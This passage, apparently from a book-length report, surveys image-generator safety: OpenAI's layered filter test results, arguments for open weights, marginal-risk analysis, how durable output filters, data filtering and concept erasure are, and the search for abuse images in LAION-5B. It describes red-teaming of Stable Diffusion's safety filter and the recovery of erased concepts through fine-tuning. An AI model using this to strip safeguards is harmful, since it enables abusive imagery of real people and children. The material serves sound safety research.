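OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, ChatGPT Images 2.0, gives results for each layer. OpenAI tested the system with 3,112 prompts it had designed to produce forbidden pictures. With the filters' decisions ignored, the image model produced 685 pictures that an automated grader judged to break the rules. The check on pictures caught 598, and the check on prompts caught 60 of the remaining 87. The other 27, about 0.9% of the attempts, would have reached the user.

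Someone with the weights and no filters would have received all 685, or 22%. The difference is a rough measure of how much the filters block, at least for these prompts. Someone with the weights could also fine-tune the model to produce more such pictures.

ChatGPT Images 2.0 also has a thinking mode, which reasons about a request before drawing. OpenAI had trained this mode to turn forbidden requests into safe ones, so only 6.7% of its pictures broke the rules. The filters caught 87.5% of these, compared with 96.1% in the ordinary mode. About 0.8% of all attempts got past the filters, a similar result to the ordinary mode's.

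In the September tests, 1.09% and 1.41% of attack prompts succeeded against the two models in ChatGPT Images 2.5, compared with 1.64% for version 2.0. None of these differences was statistically significant. Version 2.0 did worse than in April, perhaps because OpenAI had changed the test. No prompts about extremism succeeded against the new models, but about 3% of those about other wrongdoing did.

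Filters are more useful when the operator also keeps records. At the September average rates, someone who sent 100 attack prompts to the safer of the two new models would get about one forbidden picture and trigger the filters about 22 times. An operator can look for such patterns. OpenAI does this for biological misuse, using automated systems and human reviewers, and suspends some of the accounts involved.

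Google, OpenAI's red team and Eshoo had not emphasised biological misuse in 2022. ChatGPT Images 2.0 can draw detailed diagrams with a lot of legible text, so OpenAI tested whether it could illustrate how to make dangerous substances such as toxins. A bioweapons expert judged that, in a few cases, the pictures were accurate enough to potentially help a novice. OpenAI therefore applied the safeguards it uses for models with high biological capability. The example strengthens the case for hosting, because a developer that keeps the weights can add protection against a danger it had not foreseen.

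OpenAI has also tried to make its pictures identifiable after they leave the service. Each picture's file includes information about its origin, and since version 2.5 each picture has also had an invisible watermark, Google DeepMind's SynthID. OpenAI acknowledges that no single method of identification is enough.

All the test results come from OpenAI, which designed the prompts to be difficult and warns that they do not represent ordinary use. Its automated grader can also make mistakes. Outsiders can send similar prompts to ChatGPT, but they cannot see the pictures the filters block, so they cannot repeat OpenAI's measurements for each layer.

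## The case for releasing image generators openly

People who use a hosted image generator have to trust the company that runs it, because they cannot inspect the model or check the company's figures. This dependence was central to the argument for open release that Stability AI made to Congress three times in 2023.

### Stability AI's case before Congress

Stability AI's *Implications of AI for the Creative Process*, a paper for the House of Representatives, says the purpose of releasing models openly is "to promote access for all". Emad Mostaque's letter to the Senate, which the company summarised in *Advocating for Open Models in AI Oversight*, put more weight on oversight. He expected AI to become the backbone of the digital economy and wrote that "it is essential that the public can scrutinize" how it develops.

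Brooks, Stability AI's head of public policy, gave the fullest version of the argument in *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*. Brooks pointed out that opaque systems already determined what people saw on social media and which advertisements they were shown. Users could neither examine these systems nor build their own, and the dominant firms had little reason to let them. Brooks feared that the same would happen with AI if a few large companies owned all the important models.

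Open models would help in several ways, according to Brooks. Researchers and authorities could look inside a model for faults instead of trusting its developer. Small firms could build on a finished model without spending tens of millions of dollars on one of their own, and could fine-tune it to reduce bias or other unwanted behaviour. A hospital or law firm could run it in-house without sending confidential data to a supplier. Many open models were small enough to run on ordinary computers, and some on phones.

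Brooks had evidence that people wanted such models. Developers had downloaded Stability AI's models over 100 million times by November 2023, and by one outside estimate Stable Diffusion had produced up to 80% of all AI-generated images. One person can download a model many times, so the download count is a poor measure of the number of users.

Brooks conceded that open models pose "unique challenges" for preventing misuse, and proposed four layers of defence: safer training, filters on hosted services, laws against harmful uses, and tools that detect harmful content. Someone who runs a model at home can leave out the filters, leaving only the other three layers. Brooks still concluded that existing AI should remain "presumptively open".

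The company had a commercial interest in this conclusion, since it sold help with customising and running its models. It was also becoming less open, and in 2023 it stopped explaining how it trained its main image generators. With only the weights, outsiders can carry out some of the scrutiny that Brooks described, but they cannot check the training data.

### Which benefits require the weights

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) examined similar benefits more critically. Its 25 authors came mostly from universities and non-profit groups, though some worked for companies that publish or host open models, such as Meta and Hugging Face. They called a model open if its weights were widely available, even if the developer withheld other parts.

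Private use depends most clearly on having the model's weights. A hosted service must receive the user's prompt, whereas a downloaded model can run offline. This privacy also prevents others from noticing abuse. Many households can now afford the hardware. Martindale (2026) reports in *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana* that Alibaba's open-weight Qwen-Image-2.1 can run on an RTX 3090, a gaming card, and produce a picture in under 30 seconds.

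Researchers also need the weights for some studies. They have to look inside a network to study how it represents a face, for example. To repeat an experiment, they need the same model, but operators regularly retire old ones. Safety filters can also interfere with research. Kapoor and colleagues cite a team that needed a model without filters because it was simulating human behaviour online, including toxic speech.

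Some other research, such as tracing a stereotype to its origin, requires the training pictures as well as the weights, and few developers of open models publish those pictures. A company could also give selected researchers access to its data and model without giving everyone a copy. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) treats such alternatives as ways of pursuing the same goals as open release.

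Low cost was a much better argument for releasing the weights in 2022 than it is now. When Stable Diffusion came out, DALL·E 2 still had a waiting list and had begun to charge. In late September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, which ranks image generators by public vote, listed Meta's hosted Muse Image at $10 per 1,000 pictures. Voters preferred it to every open-weight model on the list. Someone who just wants good, cheap pictures no longer has to download anything. Clément Delangue's argument that people learn about AI by trying it doesn't require releasing the weights either, since people learned by using DALL·E Mini on a free website.

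Published weights can still push prices down, because other companies can offer the same model. Ideogram charged $100 per 1,000 pictures for the highest setting of its open-weight Ideogram 4.0. The hosting company Fal charged $17.50 for a faster version that scored only slightly lower.

Competition among companies that build products is one of the stronger arguments for publishing weights. A small firm with its own copy can keep working if the developer raises its prices, closes its service or changes its rules. Kapoor and colleagues doubted that this benefit would extend to everyone who trains models or makes chips. Training Llama 2, a family of open language models, would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 rental prices, and publishing it did not make the next model any cheaper to train from scratch.

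Supporters of open release also argued that open weights spread the power to decide what a model may do. Baidu could block pictures of Tiananmen Square for all users of its hosted generator, but a developer cannot impose such a rule on people who can retrain their own copies. Cheap hosted access does not give users that freedom. This freedom is also the benefit most closely tied to the risk, because people can remove a rule against sexual pictures of real people in the same way.

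### The marginal-risk argument

Defenders of openness often respond to examples of misuse by asking what people could have done without the released model. Kapoor and colleagues turned this question into a method for estimating marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools make possible. For instance, a language model that describes a dangerous virus may add little risk if the same facts are easy to find on the web.

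Their method has six steps. They applied it to non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual images of a real person that someone makes or shares without consent:

1. **Identify the threat.** Individuals, or groups on platforms such as Reddit and Telegram, alter pictures of public figures or of people they know.
2. **Establish the existing risk.** People had long used Photoshop for this, and later face-swapping programs. A single Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women by 2020.
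3. **Establish the existing defences.** Social media companies can remove the pictures, and the non-profit Stop NCII coordinates removals across platforms. The older software had already spread too widely for anyone to recall it.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** Users can fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person. Once someone shares the result, others can use it without any skill in editing pictures. A company can enforce safeguards on a hosted model, while people with the weights can easily get round them. There had already been several cases with real victims.
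5. **Consider how easily society could defend itself.** Many image generators run on an iPhone or MacBook, so stopping their spread is generally not feasible. It is feasible to act against models that someone has tailored for abuse, and against the pictures themselves.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** Safeguards on future models would not affect those already released, and abusers can move to small or encrypted platforms.

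They concluded that open models posed "considerable marginal risk" for this kind of abuse and that good defences seemed hard to find. But in February 2024 they judged the added risk low for software that searches automatically for security flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use AI too. They expected these judgements to change as models improved.

The method therefore gives weaker support for releasing image generators than for releasing other kinds of open model. It does not show that the remaining risks are small. Kapoor and colleagues assessed seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those studies neither demonstrated an added risk nor ruled one out.

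How much an open release adds depends on what it is compared with. When Stability AI and its partners published Stable Diffusion in August 2022, people could already fake photographs by hand, and some could use DALL·E 2 under OpenAI's supervision, but nobody outside the laboratories had the weights of a model as good as Stable Diffusion. Its release therefore added more than a similar one would have a year later. If each new developer compares its model only with the best open one so far, every release can seem to add little even when the releases together add a lot.

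*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that a model adds little risk if it only offers what is already cheaply available elsewhere, but finds that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with those alternatives. A comparison on the day of release also cannot settle the matter, because users may later fine-tune the model and weaken its protections. Kapoor and colleagues noted that their own method does not weigh the added risk against the benefits or against the drawbacks of keeping a model closed, and that it cannot cover dangers nobody has foreseen.

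### How quickly public models caught up

A developer might also argue that withholding a model is pointless because someone else will soon publish one that is just as good. Release dates provide a rough test of this argument.

Artificial Analysis shows visitors two pictures made from the same prompt, without naming the models, and asks which they prefer. It converts the votes into Elo scores, a system that began in chess. In the usual version, the expected share of votes for the higher-scoring model is:

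share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the difference between the two scores. Equal scores mean an even split of the votes, and a 100-point lead means about 64% of them. The table uses the site's scores from late September 2026. When both models have scores, a public model counts as matching a closed one if its score is at least as high.

| Closed system | Announced or released | Score | Public model | Weights available | Score | Delay |
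|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E | January 2021 | None | DALL·E Mega | By June 2022 | None | Up to 17 months |
| DALL·E 2 | April 2022 | 542 | Stable Diffusion, first version | August 2022 | None (455 for version 1.5) | 4 months, but probably not a match |
| DALL·E 2 | April 2022 | 542 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | December 2022 | 548 | 8 months |
| Google's Nano Banana | August 2025 | 986 | FLUX.2 [dev] | November 2025 | 1,000 | 3 months |
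| OpenAI's GPT Image 1 | April 2025 | 1,010 | Ideogram 4.0, highest setting | June 2026 | 1,011 | 14 months |
| Google's Nano Banana Pro | November 2025 | 1,100 | None by late September 2026 | | | At least 10 months |

The first pair is the least certain, because neither model has a score and DALL·E Mega had less than a quarter as many weights as DALL·E. Another public model, Rombach and colleagues' latent diffusion model, may have caught up sooner. It did better than DALL·E on the usual statistical measure of how closely images resemble real photographs. CompVis published weights for it in December 2021 and an updated model in April 2022, which would put the delay at 11 to 15 months.

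Stable Diffusion was as widely available as DALL·E 2 before it was as good. Version 1.5, from October 2022, scored 87 points lower than DALL·E 2, so voters would be expected to choose DALL·E 2 about 62% of the time. The August version was probably no better. Version 2.1 matched DALL·E 2 in December, eight months after OpenAI announced DALL·E 2 but only three months after the company opened it to everyone.

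How long an open-weight model took to match Nano Banana in 2025 depends on which voting site is used. Pandaily's *Tencent Hunyuan Image 3.0* (2025) reports that Tencent's open-weight model overtook Nano Banana on LMArena by 5 October, within about two months of Nano Banana's release. On Artificial Analysis, Tencent's model is 42 points behind, so the table lists FLUX.2 [dev] as the first match.

The 14-month delay for GPT Image 1 also depends on how a match is defined. FLUX.2 [dev] was only 10 points behind GPT Image 1 in November 2025, a difference most people would barely notice. Counting that as a match would halve the delay to seven months.

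Closed models currently have a clear lead. In late September 2026, the 17 highest-scoring models on Artificial Analysis' list were all closed. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst, was 160 points ahead of Qwen-Image-2.1, the best open-weight model, and would be expected to win about 72% of votes against it. On 29 November, Arena (2026) also ranked these two as the best closed and the best open model for art prompts. The gap there was about 200 points, so the leader would be expected to win three votes in four. Arena put Qwen-Image-2.1 at 86% of the leader's score, but that percentage means little because the zero point of an Elo scale is arbitrary.

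The gap may have widened over the past year. In December 2025, the best open-weight model in LMArena's *Text-to-Image Arena* (2025) was 112 points behind OpenAI's leading model, although that ranking covered all kinds of prompts. The point difference between two models can also change within months. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* showed OpenAI's GPT Image 2 ahead of Nvidia's open-weight Cosmos3-Super-Text2Image by 109 points in June 2026 and by 178 points in late September.

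A safer measure of how far open models trail closed ones is the age of the closed models they can match. TechNode's *MiniMax releases H3-Image weights, says model can generate 4K images* (2026) reports that the Chinese company MiniMax published the model's weights in November 2026. In Arena's art ranking that month, H3-Image was 25th, two places below Nano Banana Pro, a closed model that was then a year old. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight general-purpose models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, but it measured capability with tests, so the two delays are only roughly comparable.

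### What the imitators borrowed

These dates partly support the claim that withholding models is futile, because each closed system of 2021 and 2022 had a public rival within a year and a half. A laboratory that withholds a model may therefore give up the benefits of openness for a delay of only a few months.

But the imitators of 2021 and 2022 built on work the laboratories had published. Both teams had read the laboratories' papers, and both relied on OpenAI's published model CLIP, which ranked DALL·E Mini's pictures, filtered the LAION list and processed Stable Diffusion's prompts. Without CLIP, someone would first have had to build a similar model, and nobody knows how long that would have taken. Even when the laboratories kept their finished generators to themselves, their decisions about what to publish clearly affected how quickly others could imitate them.

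Newer developers still build on published work. Willison (2025), in *Qwen-Image*, notes that the first image generator from Alibaba's Qwen team uses a type of network that researchers originally proposed for Stable Diffusion 3. But large companies can now supply other parts themselves. Alibaba used its own model to write many of its training captions, and Nvidia adapted one of its own language models to generate pictures. Withholding a single component like CLIP would probably slow such companies less than it would have slowed the eight people behind DALL·E Mini.

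Even a short delay can be useful if platforms, lawmakers and the police use it to prepare. A delay is much less useful once a comparable model is public, because people who want to misuse one can download that instead. Stability AI and its partners made later restraint less effective by releasing Stable Diffusion in 2022, so the argument that someone else will release a model anyway is stronger for a developer in 2026 than it was for Stability AI then.

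### Open-weight models in 2025 and 2026

Most companies that publish the weights of image generators now also sell hosted access, and several withhold the weights of their best models. Black Forest Labs, for example, published the weights of FLUX.2 [dev] in November 2025 but offers FLUX.2 [pro], [flex] and [max] only through hosted services. [dev] is nearly as good as the best of these, which scores only 27 points higher. Free weights can attract developers who later pay for convenience or slightly better pictures.

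Alibaba holds back more. It released the first Qwen-Image in August 2025 with 20 billion weights and the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. It did not release the weights of Qwen-Image-3.0, which came out in July 2026. Two months later it published Qwen-Image-2.1, a smaller and weaker model with 7 billion weights. *Alibaba Cloud lance Qwen-Image-2.1, un modèle IA de génération d'images* reports that some observers noticed Alibaba had replaced the Apache licence for this release.

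Artificial Analysis lists versions 2 and 3 of Ideogram as closed, but the company published the weights of version 4.0 in June 2026 while continuing to sell access. Krea, which makes software for artists, has an open-weight model in FLUX.1 Krea [dev], from July 2025, but none of the three versions of Krea 2 on Artificial Analysis's list is labelled open-weight. MiniMax released H3-Image both as a download and through a paid API. Tencent published the weights of Hunyuan Image 3.0 under its own licence, but the preview of version 3.5 is listed as closed.

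Nvidia published the weights of Nemotron-Labs-Image-30B-A3B on 25 November 2026 under narrower terms. 凤凰网's *英伟达开放新生图模型权重，完整框架部分评测超GPT Image 2* (2026) reports that the licence permits only non-commercial research and evaluation. Few people could run the model at home anyway, because Nvidia recommends running it on four H100s, its data-centre processors. Nvidia sells those processors, so it can profit from a free model that gives researchers a reason to use them.

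Nvidia's results also depend on a larger system around the published generator, in which other models plan the picture, compare up to four attempts and keep the best. Nvidia reports that this system scored 86.0 on BizGenEval, against 83.2 for GPT Image 2, but that GPT Image 2 led on two other tests. On one of those, GenEval2, *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* reports that the same generator scored 31.71 without the larger system and 52.56 with it. Someone who downloads only the generator will probably get results closer to the lower figure.

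## Which safeguards last once the weights are public

Safeguards can depend on software outside the image generator, just as Nvidia's generator does worse without the other models that plan and check its pictures. People who download a model get the effects of any changes the developer made to the training data or the weights, but they choose what other software to run.

### Stable Diffusion's output filter

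In its post on the public release of Stable Diffusion, Stability AI wrote that the model's adjustable output filter could remove outputs "that may not be desired by the model user". By that description, the filter protected users from images they did not want to see but did little to protect other people from a user who wanted those images.

*Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) uses the public code to explain how the filter made its decisions. The filter uses CLIP to compare the picture with 17 fixed embeddings, lists of numbers that each represent an unwanted concept. It blacks out the picture if its cosine similarity to any of them is above a set threshold. If the picture is close to any of three further embeddings, which represent depictions of children, the filter lowers its thresholds and so blocks more.

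The developers published the safety filter's 17 concepts as numbers, without the words they stood for. Hugging Face's *Add safety module functionality to readme*, an addition to a model card, describes the concealment as intentional. The developers told Rando and colleagues that they had wanted to limit users' exposure to explicit content. The researchers identified 15 of the concepts exactly and the other two very closely. All 17 concerned sex or nudity. The filter did not check for violence or gore, even in pictures of children, and no documentation warned people who built apps on Stable Diffusion. Two years later, *DiffGuard* (2024) still criticised the lack of documentation.

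The filter also blocked harmless pictures. When Rando and colleagues asked for pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the filter rejected 8 of 15 attempts, but it rejected none when they named Joe Biden or Penelope Cruz instead. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023), which describes a method of steering pictures away from unwanted content, did not use the filter in its measurements because the filter raised too many false alarms. False alarms also give ordinary users a reason to turn a filter off.

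The developers added the filter only three days before the public release, so researchers with early access had little time to test it. People who run the model at home can leave the filter out. If DALL·E 2 had been open, they could also have left out the change OpenAI made to diversify its pictures of people. Such safeguards are still useful to a company that builds a website on an open model, because the site's visitors cannot remove them.

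### Filtering the training pictures

Rando and colleagues thought that carefully selecting the training data would probably prevent unsafe uses much better than any output filter. OpenAI had tried this with DALL·E 2 and described the results in 2022. It trained classifiers to find sexual and graphically violent pictures, starting with a few hundred examples of what to remove and what to keep. People then labelled more pictures, chosen to correct the classifiers' mistakes.

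OpenAI set the filters to catch nearly all the unwanted pictures, even if that meant losing many good ones. It reasoned that a developer can always train a model on more material later, but that removing something the model has already learned is much harder. The filters removed about 5% of the data, and most of those pictures did not break OpenAI's rules.

To measure the effect of filtering, OpenAI trained two versions of its earlier model GLIDE with the same settings, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered data. The filtered version generally produced less explicit or violent content when asked for it, but it also drew fewer women. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version produced more men than women, while the filtered version produced almost only men.

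OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in sexual contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers might be biased too. Filtering made the word "woman" 14% less frequent in the captions and "man" only 6% less frequent. If the two words had been equally common before, "woman" would have fallen to about 48% of their combined uses. This is a small shift, so either the filters affected some subjects much more than others or the model exaggerated the imbalance.

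OpenAI corrected much of this by making some of the remaining pictures count for more in training. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of cats and dogs, and a filter removes half the cats and three quarters of the dogs. Cats now outnumber dogs two to one, but counting each dog twice restores the balance. For the real data, OpenAI trained a small classifier to estimate the probability p that a picture came from the unfiltered dataset, as opposed to the filtered one. It then gave each picture this weight in the training loss:

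weight = p / (1 − p)

A picture with a p of 0.8 counts four times, because pictures like it are four times as common in the unfiltered data. After this correction, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were each within about 1% of their original values. But word counts are only a rough measure of bias, and extra weight cannot restore the variety of the pictures the filters removed.

For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened its training data filters, which enlarged the training set and reduced the bias against women. The company could take that risk more easily because its hosted service also checked prompts and images.

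Another kind of data cleaning seems not to have reduced quality. OpenAI found that the predecessors of DALL·E 2 sometimes reproduced training pictures, mostly simple graphics with many near-copies in the data. It kept only one picture from each group of near-copies, removing almost a quarter of the dataset. OpenAI then repeated its test with 50,000 prompts and found no copying. Human judges slightly preferred the new model's pictures.

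### The dispute over Stable Diffusion 2

Stability AI's stricter filter for sexual pictures in version 2.0 shaped the model's weights, so it affected everyone who used that version. In Fortune's newsletter, Meyer (2022) reported that the pictures were larger and noticeably better but that the company's choices were controversial. The Decoder quoted a moderator of the online group Unstable Diffusion, who argued that nobody restricts what an artist's brush can draw and that new tools should be just as free.

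Emad Mostaque replied that no critic had given a comprehensible reason to publish a model that included both sexual content and images of children. He also pointed out that users could fine-tune version 2.0 on sexual content. His second answer weakens his first, because people with criminal aims can try the same fine-tuning.

Users also complained that the names of artists and celebrities no longer had the expected effect, and some suspected Stability AI of removing artists' work. According to The Decoder, Mostaque blamed the new text encoder. OpenAI's CLIP had learned about many artists and celebrities, and its replacement, trained on LAION's data, had not. Because the encoder and the filter changed at the same time, the complaints are poor evidence of how filtering affected the pictures.

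*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) measured how much nudity Stable Diffusion still produced, using 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. A detection program found exposed body parts in 796 pictures from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0, so the newer model still made about half as many.

Stability AI relaxed its filtering in version 2.1, as Gandikota and colleagues note. That version still did better than version 1.5 in Artificial Analysis's public vote, so the model evidently improved despite some filtering, although the vote can't isolate the filtering's effect.

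### Erasing a concept from the weights

Training a new model on cleaner data is expensive. Gandikota and colleagues instead altered a finished one, using guidance in reverse. When the U-Net receives the name of an unwanted concept, their method trains it to move its noise prediction away from that concept:

target = ε₀(z, t) − η × (ε₀(z, t, c) − ε₀(z, t))

Here z is the noisy latent, t is the noise level and c is the name of the concept. ε₀ is the noise that an unchanged copy of the original model predicts, with or without that name, and η sets the strength of the erasure. Suppose the original model predicts 0.2 for one value in the noise without the concept and 0.3 with it. The target is then 0.1 when η is 1, and −0.1 when η is 3. Training adjusts a second copy of the model until its prediction for the concept is close to the target, so a prompt for the concept steers the picture away from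 it.

The method needs no new pictures, because the model generates its own half-finished ones to train on. Gandikota and colleagues trained for only 1,000 steps, using one picture per step. They erased an artist's style by changing only the cross-attention layers, through which the words of the prompt influence the picture, and this had little effect on other styles. To erase nudity, they changed the remaining layers, because a prompt can lead to a nude picture without mentioning nudity.

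At a strength (η) of 1, erasure reduced the number of pictures with exposed body parts from 796 to 134, less than a third of version 2.0's total. Raising η to 10 increased the reduction from 83% to 92%, but the loss in a classifier's accuracy at recognising ordinary objects in the model's pictures grew from 7% to 34%.

In a test of erasing artists' styles from the model, 13 people compared a picture with five real works by an artist and rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was to be by the same artist. The original model's imitations averaged 3.21, slightly higher than real works by similar artists. After the style was erased, the average fell to 1.12.

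Whole objects were harder to erase without affecting others. Gandikota and colleagues made ten models, each with one type of object erased. On average, the classifier's accuracy fell from 78.2% to 12.6% for the erased object, but it also fell to 63.2% for the other nine. The model with French horns erased almost never drew a recognisable one, but it also drew the other objects much worse. The model with churches erased often still drew them, but without crosses. *Fine-Grained Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion-based Foundation Models* (2025) found that erasure disproportionately damages concepts closely related to the target.

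Gandikota and colleagues concluded that developers could safely distribute a model after erasing a concept from it, because users would have no separate filter to remove. But *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025), which Gandikota later co-wrote, distinguishes between methods that steer a model away from a concept and methods that destroy its ability to draw it. A model that has only been steered away from a concept may still contain most of what it needs to draw it.

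### What happens after further training

Fine-tuning can bring back erased concepts even when nobody intends it to. *Unstable Unlearning* (2024) was an early account of this problem. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes it happening after training on unrelated data and notes that researchers rarely test for it.

In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) erased guns from Stable Diffusion with several methods and then fine-tuned each model on four pictures of a dog. With Gandikota and colleagues' method, guns appeared in 2% of tests after erasure and in 24% after fine-tuning. A user who only wants pictures of a pet could weaken a safeguard without noticing, then share the altered model.

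The result depended on both the erasure method and the type of fine-tuning. Guns appeared in only 6% of tests when the researchers used an add-on to teach the model the same dog. With another erasure method, guns appeared more often before fine-tuning, in 8% of tests, but the figure rose only to 10% after the same fine-tuning that had raised the first method's figure to 24%.

Li and colleagues also developed a more durable erasure method. The attention layers in a U-Net contain many small units, called heads, that work in parallel. They found that some heads hardly change during ordinary fine-tuning. When someone fine-tunes an erased model, these heads also end up closer to their original behaviour than the others do. The new method therefore leaves the 30 most stable heads alone and erases the concept in the rest of the network. After the dog training, the rate for guns rose from 0% to 6%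 with this protection and from 0% to 34% without it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that neither their method nor existing ones can guarantee protection against someone who deliberately teaches the model the concept again.

Data filtering might be more durable, since the model never learns the unwanted material. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) examines a proposal to remove pictures of children from the training data. Removing only abuse material is not enough, because a model that has learned about children and adult sexual content separately may combine them. Experiments with abuse material would be illegal and unethical, so the researchers measured how easily models could produce a harmless substitute, images of a child wearing glasses.

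They first compared more than 20 automatic ways of detecting children. The best found 94% of the pictures of children in its test, but at that rate it would still miss millions in a dataset of billions. It also wrongly flagged many other pictures. On one dataset, it removed 27% of all pictures, although only about 7% contained children.

The filtered models needed only a few more attempts than the unfiltered ones to produce the substitute, and fine-tuning reduced this difference. Fine-tuning could also restore a concept after perfect filtering. Creţu and colleagues concluded that current methods of filtering out children offer limited protection for closed models and "no protection to open-weight models". They tested models much smaller than commercial ones, but expected filtering to work less well at a larger scale, where more pictures of children would get through.

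Filtering out children also affected innocent prompts. The models had more trouble drawing playgrounds, and they were less likely to show young women for the prompts "woman" and "mother". When OpenAI removed sexual pictures from its data, it also reduced the number of women. A developer who removes either children or sexual content to keep the two apart therefore risks distorting pictures of women.

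Filtering and erasure are still useful in an open model because they reduce the number of unwanted pictures for people who use the weights unchanged, probably including many who would never train a model. But they may not protect people who download a retrained copy.

### What developers now promise

In April 2024, ten companies, including Google, OpenAI and Stability AI, agreed to child-safety principles promoted by the non-governmental groups Thorn and All Tech Is Human. Thorn (2024) lists commitments for developing, releasing and maintaining models. Companies are to remove child sexual abuse material from their training data, report it, and address the risk of having pictures of children alongside adult sexual content. Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI*, the paper behind the principles, applies them to both open and closed models.

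The shared commitment leaves companies free to choose how to address this risk. Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* is more specific and commits the company to separating depictions of children from adult sexual content in the training data, a promise that resembles Mostaque's defence of version 2.0. Thorn's list from July 2024 does not include Alibaba, Tencent or Black Forest Labs. All three later published strong open-weight image models, though they may have taken similar measures independently.

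A later progress report, Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), found that companies had filtered several training datasets, but that more companies needed to address the risk of models combining children and sexual content. It also warned that ordinary adult-content filters can miss abuse material. The report relies partly on company-supplied information that Thorn did not verify.

Thorn wants developers of open-weight models to clean their data, test for misuse and let users report problems, as they would for a closed model. It also asks them to invest in research on safeguards that can withstand later manipulation. Invisible watermarks and other ways of identifying AI images could help after release, but Thorn found that almost no open-source releases included them.

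Testing before release matters more for an open model than for a hosted one, because the developer cannot correct copies that people have already downloaded. Stability AI's *Annual Integrity Transparency Report*, which covers the year to April 2025, describes assessing datasets and risks before releasing any new model. These checks protect the public only if the developer is willing to delay, change or withhold a model that does badly.

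The developer of an open model also needs to test the weights alone, and again after the kinds of fine-tuning that users commonly do. Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2 Model Card* (2026) describes tests of a hosted image generator in eight categories of harm. Testers looked for weaknesses, the developers fixed them, and the testers tried again. The number of problems fell significantly, and most of those that remained took moderate to high effort to reproduce. But these tests focused on the safeguards in Microsoft's products, so they provide little evidence of what the weights would do without them. The law limits testing models for child sexual abuse material, and Thorn has called for public-private partnerships that would make it possible to do this testing lawfully and safely.

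| Safeguard | What it prevents | Cost in quality | Does it outlast release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's output filter | Many sexual pictures, but not violent ones | Blocks some harmless pictures | Only if whoever runs the model keeps it |
| Removing sexual and violent training pictures | Some explicit and violent output | Fewer pictures of women, unless the developer corrects for this | Yes in unaltered weights, but fine-tuning can reverse it |
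| Removing training pictures of children | Makes pictures of children slightly harder to produce | Loses many harmless pictures and distorts related subjects | Offers no real protection against someone who fine-tunes the model |
| Removing near-copies from the training data | Reproduction of training pictures | None found; judges slightly preferred the results | Yes in unaltered weights |
| Concept erasure | Most pictures of the erased concept | Damages other subjects, especially related ones | Partly; even unrelated fine-tuning can weaken it |
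| Testing before release | Release of a model with known faults, if the developer acts on the results | None directly | Fixes to the weights last only as long as the methods above; fixes to hosted software do not carry over |

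## Illegal, biased and copied material from the training images

Many of the faults that developers try to filter out or erase come from a model's training images. LAION had published the list of images used to train Stable Diffusion, so outsiders could search it, and in 2023 they found images of child sexual abuse. Other researchers measured stereotypes in Stable Diffusion's images of people and showed that the model could reproduce a few of its training images almost exactly. Outsiders could run only some of these checks on DALL·E 2 and Imagen, because OpenAI and Google kept the training data private.

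### The search for abuse images in LAION-5B

Around September 2023 David Thiel, the chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, began looking for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in LAION-5B. An outsider had reported suspicious entries to the group after failing to get anyone else to act. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, Thiel explained that people who used the dataset had long exchanged anecdotes about such material but that nobody had measured it. The law generally forbids people to go looking for abuse images, so the team needed a method that never required them to download or view one:

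1. LAION's own detector had estimated how likely each picture was to be sexual. The team took the addresses with the highest estimates and sent them to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches a picture, computes a fingerprint of it and compares this with the fingerprints of known abuse images.
2. The team passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may look at such pictures. They confirmed the real ones and discarded mistakes.
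3. The team then searched LAION's data for pictures with similar content to the confirmed ones. This produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates for PhotoDNA.
4. PhotoDNA recognises only known images. For the rest, a classifier from the child-safety group Thorn estimated the probability of abuse, and the Canadian centre checked the highest-scoring pictures.
5. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States supplied a second kind of fingerprint, which the team compared with fingerprints in LAION's own files. Any change to a picture breaks this kind of match, but the comparison needs no downloads.

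By default, PhotoDNA accepted five addresses a second. Checking all 5.85 billion at that rate would have taken 37 years, so the team focused on the entries most likely to contain illegal material. It examined more than 32 million, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023).

Thiel (2023) published the results on 20 December in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reported that the team had found 3,226 suspected abuse images and that outside organisations had confirmed 1,008 of them. That is about one confirmed image for every 5.8 million entries on the list.

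The true number is probably higher. About 30% of the addresses the team checked no longer worked, and Thiel expected abuse images to disappear from the web faster than other pictures. He told Hendrix his "gut feeling" was that the true number was two to five times what the team had found.

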